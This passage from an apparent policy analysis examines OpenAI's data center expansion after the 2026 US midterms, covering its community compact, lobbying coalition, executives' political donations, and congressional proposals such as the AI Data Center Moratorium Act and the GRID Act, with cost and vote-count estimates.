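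Earlier pledges do not seem to have eased public concern about data centers. In February 2026, a month after Microsoft and OpenAI made theirs, 70% of Wisconsin voters polled by Marquette University Law School said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, up from 55% six months earlier. Both companies had projects in the state. This is weak evidence, since most of those voters had probably never heard of the pledges, and opinion might have soured even more without them.

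### How Democrats received the compact

Democratic officials seem to have said little about the compact, but they were already skeptical of this kind of promise. In January, seven technology companies responded to an inquiry from three Senate Democrats by offering to pay more of their energy costs. Nilsen (2026), in *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs*, noted that few regulations would hold them to these offers.

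The compact meets some Democratic demands better than others. Its limit on NDAs has exceptions but is otherwise close to what Hinojosa and Warnock want. It does not rule out the tax breaks that both oppose. OpenAI offers residents a say in how it builds, while Hinojosa wants communities to decide "if and how" data centers come.

Supporters of a national moratorium have even less reason to be satisfied. The compact covers the terms on which OpenAI builds but not how much it builds, and Friar said the next day that the expansion would continue, according to Reuters.

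Acton may be easier to win over in Ohio because she has asked for conditions instead of an outright halt. Her list includes costs, transparency and community benefit agreements, which the compact addresses. But the compact does not cover the Pike County campus, so OpenAI would have to offer her those terms separately and get SB Energy to accept them.

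## OpenAI's decision to keep building, and its lobbying

In her CNBC interview on 6 November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained why the company would not slow its expansion. She said the question the midterms raised for her was "how do we keep investing to meet customer demand". OpenAI would keep working on its relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need", Reuters reported.

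### Customer demand and local consent

Friar said that the demand for AI "is real" and that anyone who disputed this was making "a losing argument", according to Landymore.

The case for building is stronger than those remarks suggest. People all over the country use what a data center produces, while the noise and power lines affect a few thousand neighbors. If each town considers only its own interests, it can reasonably refuse, and the country ends up with less of something many people want. Airports and landfills have the same problem. Large campuses also take years to build, so a pause in 2027 could cause a shortage in 2029 that nobody could fix quickly. On this view, a company should compensate the neighbors and build, which is roughly what OpenAI proposes.

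Critics reply that demand for AI is not consent to a local project. Landymore argued that OpenAI should pay attention to voters' demands as well as customers'. The day after the election, Brown (2026) wrote in *How BAAJA Would Benefit AI Data Centers* that voters had rejected the "inevitability" of the rush to build. A ChatGPT subscriber in Boston has not consented on behalf of a farmer in Ohio. Someone can also use ChatGPT every day and vote against a data center next door without contradiction.

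Friar's argument also has an economic gap, because strong sales show that a product is worth making only if its price covers its full cost, including the cost to people who never buy it. When a new campus pushes up wholesale electricity prices, other households pay part of that cost, which ChatGPT's price doesn't reflect. Her case would be much stronger if OpenAI could show it was keeping its January promise not to raise anyone's electricity prices.

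Even full compensation would not satisfy everyone, because some residents don't want to sell. Whether they should have a veto or only a right to payment depends on values rather than on OpenAI's growth figures.

### The reported review of 2027 capacity

Two days before Friar's interview, OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their forecast of the company's 2027 computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The Journal cited one person familiar with the matter. As of 6 November, OpenAI had not announced any cuts, postponements or cancellations.

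Since then, OpenAI does not appear to have delayed or canceled any project because of the election. Its two largest projects moved forward. Effingham County approved the site plan for Camellia on 17 November, and Pike County's commissioners approved their term sheet the next day. But neither approval is much evidence about 2027, because neither campus is due to open before 2028.

A revision for 2027 would more likely involve sites already under construction, such as those in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, or capacity OpenAI rents from other companies. The Texas sites are the most exposed to new state restrictions because Hinojosa takes office in January.

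One anonymous source is weak evidence, but the report is plausible. It would have been strange for executives not to discuss the results the morning after. The report is also consistent with Friar's statement, because a company can keep investing while expecting some of its buildings to open late. She was raising money at the time, so she had good reason to emphasize the investing.

### What a delay would cost

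In a podcast interview summarized by Shortform (2026), Friar said OpenAI would not have enough compute in 2026 and that she expected shortfalls through 2027. She had earlier called compute "the binding constraint" on AI development, according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*. A company short of compute has to divide it between training new models and running existing ones, and may have to limit customers' use, charge more or postpone a product.

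Friar's rule of thumb is that 1 GW of computing power brings in about $10 billion a year and costs about $50 billion to build. That cost is in line with OpenAI's commitments as of November 2025, which Fortune (2025) put at about $1.4 trillion for 30 GW, or about $47 billion per gigawatt.

Her figures give a rough idea of why OpenAI would rather pay more for power than accept a moratorium:

- If 1 GW opens four months late, OpenAI misses about $3.3 billion in revenue over that period.
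- At $100 per megawatt-hour, running 1 GW of computers for a year takes about $876 million of electricity.
- If that price doubled, the extra cost would take almost four years to reach $3.3 billion.

The comparison overstates the cost of a delay because it counts revenue rather than profit and ignores that a campus that opens late may also close late. A four-month pause on permits does not necessarily delay an opening by four months. Friar listed many other bottlenecks, including power, memory chips and skilled workers. If a site is still waiting for gas turbines, a slow permit may not delay its opening.

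Who bears the cost of a delay depends on the contract. In Pike County, OpenAI pays rent only on finished capacity, so a delay would leave it without the computers but owing nothing for them. In Effingham County, OpenAI is the developer and has already bought the land, so it has more of its own money at risk. In Michigan, the power contracts bind an Oracle subsidiary. If the data center opened late but the minimum payments started on time, Oracle could owe DTE for power it was not using.

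A political fight can also raise financing costs, even for projects that open on schedule. Friar denied suggestions that OpenAI had scaled back its fundraising during the fall in AI stocks, Reuters reported. That same week, prospective investors in its rival Anthropic were pushing for a valuation below the $1.5 trillion under discussion. A one-percentage-point rise in financing costs would add $500 million a year to the cost of a $50 billion campus. At a leased site, the developer would pay this first, but would probably try to recover it through the rent on later deals.

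A delay could even help OpenAI if demand is weaker than it expects. A campus earning $10 billion a year would need five years of revenue to match its construction cost, before paying for power, staff or interest. Filling 30 GW would take about $300 billion in annual revenue, 23 times the roughly $13 billion that Fortune reported in 2025. OpenAI could reach that in about a year and a half if it kept growing 70% a quarter, but very few companies sustain growth close to that.

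Friar's record as a forecaster gives some reason for caution. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (May 2026), she responded to concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets. She said the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", but would not say it had met every target. OpenAI also declined to disclose its revenue.

### Building somewhere else

OpenAI could get some capacity without opening new US campuses. Friar pointed to OpenAI's relationships with "all of the hyperscalers", which can rent it space in data centers they already have. That would help if they had room to spare, but building more would meet opposition from the same voters.

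*US election backlash reshapes AI data center expansion strategies* (Hess, 2026) reports that Nvidia is turning toward retrofitting small existing facilities. An existing building usually has a grid connection and suitable zoning, so it may need few new approvals. But providing 1 GW would take 40 facilities at 25 MW each, the limit several Ohio towns adopted in November, and matching OpenAI's share of Pike County would take 320.

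Small sites are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones. A company can spread users' requests over many buildings, but the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. Retrofitting older buildings could therefore free space at the big campuses for training, but it probably can't replace them. The older buildings may also need new cooling and wiring. Nvidia has less reason to care which kind of site gets built, since it sells chips to both.

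OpenAI could also build abroad. In 2025 it announced a 1 GW Stargate site in Abu Dhabi. But the US government controls exports of advanced chips, so a foreign campus would avoid some local politics but depend more on federal decisions. Moving abroad would also weaken OpenAI's argument that the US needs these data centers at home.

There is little sign so far that the election is driving companies overseas. Reuters noted that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, was considering a larger data center project in Brazil, but ByteDance had no obvious reason to tie that decision to the US midterms. Google chose Wyoming for its $17 billion project. If OpenAI faces a hostile state, its easiest alternative, too, is probably to build in a friendlier state.

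### The American Infrastructure Alliance

OpenAI was also preparing to influence state rules before the vote. On 28 September, it joined other companies and several unions in launching the American Infrastructure Alliance, which describes itself as the first nationwide coalition of labor and business of its kind (American Infrastructure Alliance, 2026).

Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance wants to work with state and local officials on standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes in return to head off moratoriums. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, described its first job more bluntly as stopping states from blocking data centers. Both descriptions are fair, because a company that accepts rules to avoid a ban is still lobbying against the ban.

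The coalition's corporate backers are OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and QTS, a data center operator that Blackstone owns. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet metal workers, ironworkers and insulators. Nichols called the coalition "multimillion-dollar" but gave no exact budget and did not say how much came from OpenAI. The coalition planned to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

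OpenAI has major projects in the first three of those states, and all three have since elected Democratic governors who promised to reexamine data centers. One of the alliance's ads in Texas appealed to Greg Abbott, who lost five weeks after the launch, so the alliance now has to persuade Hinojosa.

Unions may be OpenAI's best asset in its lobbying. Hinojosa and Acton both want data center developers to use union labor, and a moratorium would stop work for many of the same union members. Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, said that blanket bans would "threaten good middle-class jobs".

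OpenAI had been courting the building trades since at least March, when it promised their national federation $1.5 million over five years for training and recruitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that reaching 10 GW would require 20% more tradespeople than there are today. The unions are useful to OpenAI politically, and it needs their members to build the campuses.

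The alliance's own poll in Ohio found that 67% of respondents had an unfavorable view of data centers and 18% a favorable one. The numbers flipped when the pollsters described data centers that came with pledges to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. This suggests that some opponents would accept a data center on those terms. But residents of a town facing an actual proposal may trust such pledges less than the poll's respondents did.

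OpenAI also supports the industry's case through its membership in the Data Center Coalition. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that the coalition has set up advocacy groups in eight states since 2024, with names such as Texas Connects and Connected Georgia. By September, the groups' ads had nearly 54 million YouTube views in five of those states. OpenAI's membership does not show how much of its money went into the ads.

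### Greg Brockman's donations

The largest political donations linked to OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. They gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but must disclose its donors.

Leading the Future had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but they did not, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). The gift made him the PAC's largest donor of 2025.

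It is easy to confuse these gifts with one another or with OpenAI's own spending:

| Recipient | Whose money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans | $25 million | Given in 2025 |
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans | $25 million | Expected in 2026, never given |
| MAGA Inc. | Greg Brockman | $25 million | Given in 2025 |
| American Infrastructure Alliance | OpenAI | Not public | Backer since the September launch |
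| Building trades federation | OpenAI | $1.5 million | Promised over five years, for training |

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure of more than $180 million for industry-affiliated super PACs and for "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. That total includes money from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and from individuals such as Brockman, Altman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, so it is a reasonable measure of the industry's political money but not of OpenAI's.

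Brockman said he had given to Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and OpenAI stated in June that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Many of its employees were unhappy anyway. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the company's statement for them on 1 June. Ten days after the statement appeared, Brockman told staff in a Slack message that he felt "terrible" about the distraction and had no plans to give more. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance.

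The distinction between Brockman's money and OpenAI's matters for law and accounting, but it is less convincing politically. Brockman leads OpenAI's infrastructure program, according to Fortune, so he is the executive most closely associated with its data centers. Policies that make them easier to build would help OpenAI regardless of whose money was donated.

### What the money paid for

Leading the Future's main concern is AI regulation, and most of its election spending was not about data centers. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who had written a state AI bill. Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent $21.3 million for or against Bores in his congressional primary, which he lost in June. That was more than 40% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries, according to an Intercept analysis of federal filings described in Bot Mutiny's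 *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future spent much less on the general election. By 26 October it had put $7.4 million into those races while holding $34 million in cash. Democratic-aligned groups spent about 19 times as much on ads against data centers. Leading the Future may have judged that public support from the AI industry would hurt a candidate, or that the Republicans it favored would lose anyway.

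An allied nonprofit, Build American AI, did campaign directly for data centers. It had about $50 million and planned to start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). OpenAI has planned sites in Ohio and Wisconsin. Moore linked the group to the Brockmans, but that does not establish that the couple paid for its data center ads, because nonprofits of this type don't have to name their donors publicly.

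### How Democrats used the donations

Democrats seem to have attacked the industry's money in general more than OpenAI's. Hinojosa's list of Abbott's data center donors, for example, included nobody from OpenAI. Bores, who lost, told The Intercept that the spending in his race had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which suggests that it drew attention to the regulation Leading the Future opposed.

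The sharpest attacks on Brockman came from outside the Democratic Party. Organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, said in June that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR. Some people who pledged may not have cancelled, and OpenAI reportedly grew in the following quarter, so the boycott is unlikely to have seriously damaged its business.

With Democrats about to control Congress, Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. could cause OpenAI more trouble than it did during the campaign. OpenAI was already planning for the change two days before the election, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) described its plans for a post-election policy push in *Behind the Curtain* and predicted "a harsher Washington" for AI companies.

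## Democrats in Congress: a moratorium, cost rules and investigations

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some want to pass a bill that would stop nearly all of OpenAI's construction. The bill has little chance of becoming law while Donald Trump is president. Rules on who pays for data centers' power have a better chance, and Democrats can start investigations without any Republican votes.

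### What the moratorium bill would stop

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

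The Senate text is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It covers a site that meets either of these tests:

- Someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.
- It can draw more than 20 MW, and it either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

The second test would make it hard for a developer to avoid the moratorium by calling an AI data center something else, because ordinary servers rarely need that much power per rack. Splitting a campus into small pieces wouldn't help either, because adjoining sites count as one if the same company owns or operates them.

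From the day it became law, the bill would stop data center projects already under way as well as new ones, because construction or upgrading could not "commence or proceed". Ocasio-Cortez's summary mentions only new data centers and expansions, which could suggest that developers may finish what they have started.

Data centers already in operation could keep running. But the bill does not define "upgrading", which might include replacing old chips with new ones. If so, even a finished campus's chips would gradually become outdated.

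For OpenAI's projects, the results would be:

- **Abilene** could keep running, but any unfinished work there would stop.
- **The other six Stargate sites** in Epoch AI's survey would stop at whatever stage they had reached.
- **Effingham County** could not start construction, which OpenAI plans for early 2027.
- **Pike County** could not go ahead with its data center buildings. The gas plants are a harder case, because the bill's definition includes equipment on connected sites under the same ownership.

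About 23 GW of the roughly 24 GW planned at these nine sites would stop, regardless of whether OpenAI or a partner owned the buildings.

Utilities could still build the lines and substations they own, but might have nobody to sell the power to. In Michigan and Georgia, the costs other customers might bear would depend partly on whether a new federal law excused the data center from its minimum payments. The public can't see enough of either contract to tell whether it would.

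The bill would also make it harder for OpenAI to build abroad. It would ban exports of chips and servers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has laws that meet every condition, so the ban could keep that equipment from reaching OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi.

Enforcement looks weak. The bill sets no fine for breaking the moratorium. The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but that secretary will work for Trump until January 2029.

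### What would end the pause

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses;
- new data centers don't raise utility bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
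- affected communities can reject a data center.

The moratorium has no deadline. A later Congress could repeal it without meeting any of these conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. But under current Senate rules, 41 senators could block a repeal, so the temporary halt could last for years.

The bill's conditions go far beyond electric bills. Most of its findings are about job losses and the dangers of AI, and they include a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman in favor of "an effective global regulatory framework". Voters who want a data center to pay for its own substation may not want construction to wait until Congress decides how to share the wealth from AI.

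### Sanders's position and the 17 November press conference

Sanders sponsored the moratorium bill, although Gioino listed him among those who favor "democratic oversight" instead of an outright ban. After the midterms, Sanders wrote that most Americans wanted a moratorium and that there were "no more excuses, Democrats must deliver", Newsweek reported.

The two accounts are consistent if "ban" means a permanent ban, because Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to stop construction first and pass the oversight laws during the pause. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". That overstates the bill's effect, since companies could keep training models on the computers they already have.

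On 17 November, the environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference outside the Capitol in support of the bill. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, an original cosponsor, accused the Trump administration of being "asleep at the switch" on AI. Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centers were "straining our grid" and raising costs when energy prices were already very high. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call for a moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

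McGovern and Pingree will probably have more influence than most members. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's budget.

Lawrence co-founded the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Cama (2026), in *Sunrise co-founder bets on data centers in House bid*, described Lawrence's race as a test of whether opposition to data centers could win a Democratic primary. Lawrence won, but Sanders campaigned with him, so the win can't be attributed to that opposition alone.

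Their bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January, so supporters will have to reintroduce it. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably do so, but it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

### The case for a national pause

One of the better arguments for a national moratorium is that developers couldn't avoid it by moving to a friendlier county. Critics often say that moratoriums only move data centers around, which is a good objection to local ones. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the example of a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected people who shared the same air and water. A town that refuses a data center can also still pay higher bills because its utility serves one elsewhere.

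A pause could also give companies a reason to help write rules, because they couldn't build until Congress acted. If construction continues while Congress debates, more campuses will be finished before any new standards apply, and lawmakers often exempt existing projects.

A federal law would be harder to reverse than a governor's order. Texas's halt on environmental permits lasted less than eight weeks and ended soon after Abbott's defeat. Hawking (2026) pointed out in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Hinojosa's campaign had predicted Abbott would lift his moratorium after the election.

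Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a moratorium partly because of harms that fairer electricity rates would not fix. In a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats, he cited diesel fumes, noise, light and water use in dry areas. His point is reasonable, but strict permits could address most of these harms without stopping every project in the country.

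### Jobs, China and the case against

The most immediate harm would be to construction workers. OpenAI forecast 35,000 construction jobs in Pike County alone through 2032. A pause would postpone much of that work instead of eliminating it, but an electrician who lost a job in 2027 would need other income if work didn't resume until 2029. Some developers might also abandon their projects during a long halt.

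Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called a federal moratorium "idiocy" in March and warned that it would help China, according to KSL's *Lawmakers push for AI data center moratoriums as more states consider projects*. Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so Warner also has local reasons to object.

The bill's own findings help his case. They cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a slowdown, but both said they would support one if other countries slowed down too. The moratorium would apply whatever China did. The export ban would deny American chips to US allies as well as to Chinese data centers, and China could continue to build with its own chips.

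How much ground the United States would lose depends on how long construction stopped. A six-month pause might have little effect if sites were waiting for gas turbines anyway. A pause of three years, which the bill does not rule out, could do serious harm. Supporters could answer much of Warner's objection by adding an end date.

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that a moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response" to a real problem. He would let developers build but make them pay the costs they add to the electricity system.

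### Where Democrats and unions stand

| Position | Supporters |
|---|---|
| National data center moratorium | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez, Pallone, McGovern, Pingree, Maxwell Frost of Florida, Hamawy, Lawrence |
| Pause on advanced AI development | Yassamin Ansari of Arizona |
| Moratorium in Georgia, with exemptions | Raphael Warnock |
| Data Center Bill of Rights | Ro Khanna of California |
| Separate power sources for data centers | Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut |
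| No moratorium | Warner, building-trades unions |

These positions can overlap. By mid-November, Blumenthal had neither called for a moratorium nor ruled one out. Khanna's bill of rights is a resolution, which normally states principles without changing the law. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) treated it as the main alternative to Ocasio-Cortez's bill and described Khanna and Ocasio-Cortez as possible presidential candidates. Their competition could make it harder for the party to agree on one plan.

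The moratorium began as a cause of the party's left wing. About 230 environmental groups called for one in 2025, but more centrist groups did not join them, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens’ call for data center moratorium*. At first, only Sanders seemed to take up the idea in Congress. *Data center moratorium gains traction among Hill progressives* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that a handful of others, including Frost, had joined him by March 2026.

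Pallone's support matters more because his committee handles energy bills. He announced it on 24 June at a session on more modest proposals to protect ratepayers, according to *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026). A week later, the idea had won little support from many of his colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment", according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026).

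When Jeffries spoke four months before the election, he left himself room to change his mind, but he has not clearly changed it since. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has argued for stronger cost rules but does not appear to have endorsed a moratorium. The House bill started with ten sponsors, including Ocasio-Cortez, and Democrats will have at least 260 House members. More of them may sign a new version, but so far there is far more evidence of public support for the campaign than of votes for it in Congress.

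Building-trades unions want the construction work, and several belong to the lobbying alliance that OpenAI helped launch. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to address their concerns by requiring union labor after the pause, but that helps only if the pause ends soon. Unions outside construction might be more interested in the bill's protections against job losses.

### How the GRID Act would work

On 11 February, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the GRID Act, which they said would keep data centers' costs off consumers' bills (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs*, 2026).

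The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) would require private data centers with a power demand of 20 MW or more to get all their energy, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. The requirement would start 180 days after the bill became law and would apply whether or not a data center ran AI.

Data centers already running on grid power would have up to ten years to leave the grid. Until then, they would need the energy secretary to certify each year that they had not raised other customers' electricity rates. The secretary would have to consider wholesale prices and capacity charges as well as the cost of power lines. A data center that did raise rates could qualify by paying credits to offset the increase.

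That test is close to OpenAI's January promise not to raise anyone's electricity prices, and much stricter than its November promise to pay for its own power and infrastructure.

The disclosure rules may be the most useful part for residents. Companies would have to publish:

- expected power and water use, and actual use over the past five years at sites already running;
- land purchases and leases for data centers, including related agreements with governments;
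- agreements with utilities, with any discounts or tax benefits and an estimate of how much they save the company.

These rules could have revealed OpenAI's land deal in Effingham County much earlier. They should also make public the Georgia Power contract and the hidden parts of DTE's contracts. Utilities would have to disclose the agreements too, so an NDA with a developer would do little to keep them secret.

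### Moratorium and GRID Act compared

| | Moratorium Act | GRID Act |
|---|---|---|
| New sites | Stop | Allowed with their own power |
| Sites under construction | Stop | Allowed with their own power |
| Running sites | May operate but not upgrade | Must leave the grid within 10 years |
| Start | Immediately | 180 days after enactment |
| End | When Congress passes new laws and lifts it | None |
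| Fine | None stated | At least $1 million a day |

OpenAI could build faster under the GRID Act, but only where it could get power plants. Its Saline Township and Effingham County projects depend on local utilities, so both would need a new power supply. The Pike County campus is closer to complying because SoftBank and SB Energy plan 10 GW of generation. But its first 800 MW of data center capacity is due to open on AEP's network before the gas plants are ready, and the campus would later need the grid as backup. Being partly on federal land would not exempt it.

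A campus with no grid connection needs spare generating units. If it uses 1 GW and each of its gas units produces 250 MW, four units are enough when everything works. To keep running when one unit is down for maintenance and another fails, it needs six, or 1.5 GW. At the Pike County plants' price, six units would cost about $5.4 billion, compared with Sarah Friar's estimate of $50 billion to build 1 GW of computing power.

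OpenAI might therefore be able to afford the plants, but getting them is harder. Turbines are scarce, and a new site might wait years for them even though the law allowed construction. A short moratorium could delay an almost finished, grid-powered campus less than the GRID Act would.

The minimum fine might not deter a rich company. At $1 million a day, it comes to $365 million a year, less than 4% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that Friar attributes to 1 GW. The government could impose a larger fine, and would probably have to for companies to obey.

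Both bills would stop new data centers from bidding up the price households pay for grid power. Under the GRID Act, data centers would still compete with utilities for gas and turbines, which could raise electricity prices indirectly. They would also burn the gas near host communities. The bill requires their power plants to obey existing pollution laws but adds no limits on noise or emissions.

Forcing existing data centers off the grid could even raise other customers' electricity bills. In the invented example used earlier to explain fixed costs, the utility spends an extra $125 million a year to serve a data center. This brings its fixed costs to $625 million, spread over sales of 12.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so everyone pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour toward them. If the data center, which uses 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours, leaves, the charge for everyone else rises to 6.25 cents. Ten years'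 notice would reduce the problem, but some power lines take much longer to pay off. The legislation would work better if data centers that paid their full costs could stay connected.

### Hawley's pause and the chances of a cost rule

In November, Hawley called for a data center moratorium, going beyond his own bill. He was the first Republican senator to call for one, according to *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium* (Merino, 2026). His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress passed "a bill of rights giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases".

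Sanders and Hawley both want a moratorium, but Hawley's could end much sooner because its only condition concerns rates. Sanders also wants federal approval of AI products and a new deal for workers, which few Republicans would support. To work together, they would probably need a narrower bill than the one Sanders introduced.

A law on costs is more realistic. In September, Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, said Congress should turn Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge into law (Everett 2026, *Britt*). Trump also supported Jon Husted's bill on power costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it after Schumer called it "toothless".

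Edwards reported that Democrats had instead backed stronger measures such as the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centers that demand at least 150 MW cover their grid costs. Democrats could put the terms of Trump's pledge into such a bill. He would find it awkward to veto a bill requiring companies to do what he had announced they would do.

OpenAI has signed the pledge and says it wants lawmakers to make developers cover their electricity costs, so it would have trouble opposing such a requirement in principle. It would be harder to decide whether those costs include higher wholesale prices. Many people don't trust voluntary promises. Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers* cites a survey in which 75% of adults lacked confidence that developers would cover their infrastructure costs.

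### The votes needed to pass a bill

In the House, 218 votes are enough to pass a bill if every member votes. In the Senate, 51 votes pass a bill, but under current rules most bills need 60 to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will have at least 260 House seats, pending a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana, and a 56-member Senate caucus. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, they need:

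| Step | House votes | House Republicans needed | Senate votes | Senate Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bill | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| End Senate debate | n/a | n/a | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 30 | 67 | 11 |

If Democrats won both runoffs, supporters would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. They would need one more Republican for each Democrat who opposed the bill. Without the two runoff seats, if 20 House Democrats and five Democratic senators voted against a moratorium, supporters would need 50 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators.

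They are far short of that. A united Democratic caucus plus Hawley would have 57 votes in the Senate, and Warner seems unlikely to vote in favor. Two other Republican senators who had criticized data centers, Roger Marshall and Husted, lost their seats.

Republican voters are less of an obstacle than their representatives. Cohen notes that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans told Gallup they opposed a data center in their area. That might persuade some members to support cost rules. But supporting a moratorium doesn't guarantee a win. Mike Rogers, a Republican who backed one, lost Michigan's Senate race.

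Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule, or they could tax data centers through reconciliation, a budget process that requires only a simple majority. Trump could still veto the legislation, so a national moratorium is very unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind or public pressure splits his party.

If Trump were willing to sign a bill on cost rules, Democrats would need four Republican senators to support it, rather than the two-thirds majority required to override a veto.

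### Hearings and subpoenas

In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. He and 28 colleagues also wrote to OpenAI, asking it to answer their questions by 24 August, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*.

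Those letters were about recent AI security incidents, not data centers. Because Democrats were in the minority, only Republicans could schedule a hearing or issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents.

Democrats will chair the committees from January. Casar's caucus has no subpoena power, so he will need a committee chair to act on his plan. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has warned executives to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", Gioino reported.

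Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts makes a more developed case in a report she co-authored in October. It argues that major technology companies mislead the public about the costs and benefits of data centers, according to Popli's *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* highlighted the report's finding that 100 MW sites create only 100 jobs, and reported that companies had refused to provide data on permanent jobs.

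By that measure, OpenAI's plans look worse. A hundred jobs at a 100 MW site is one per megawatt. OpenAI has committed to at least 400 jobs for 3.2 GW in Effingham County, or at least one for every 8 MW. The 450 jobs expected in Saline Township come to one for every 3 MW. Large campuses need fewer people per megawatt, which weakens the argument that jobs make up for their demands on the grid.

Warren has not always been careful with figures on this subject, as with her claim about wholesale prices. Company records would either strengthen her case or show where it was wrong.

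OpenAI does not appear to have received a congressional subpoena about its data centers. The most direct request was the March letter about natural gas that three Democratic senators sent to Altman. The senators could only ask for answers because they did not control a committee that could demand them.

The power contracts would probably be the most useful documents. A committee could demand the Georgia Power contract from either company, and the state's confidentiality rules would not necessarily protect it. Members could then check the minimum bill, the collateral and how often Georgia Power may cut the campus's supply. They could also ask DTE for the calculation behind its promised savings.

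Subpoenas can be slow to enforce. If a company defies one, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but Trump's appointees would decide whether to do so. The House or Senate can also go to court, which could take months or longer. OpenAI might still cooperate to avoid looking as if it has something to hide, especially since it has promised more openness.

### Budgets and appointments

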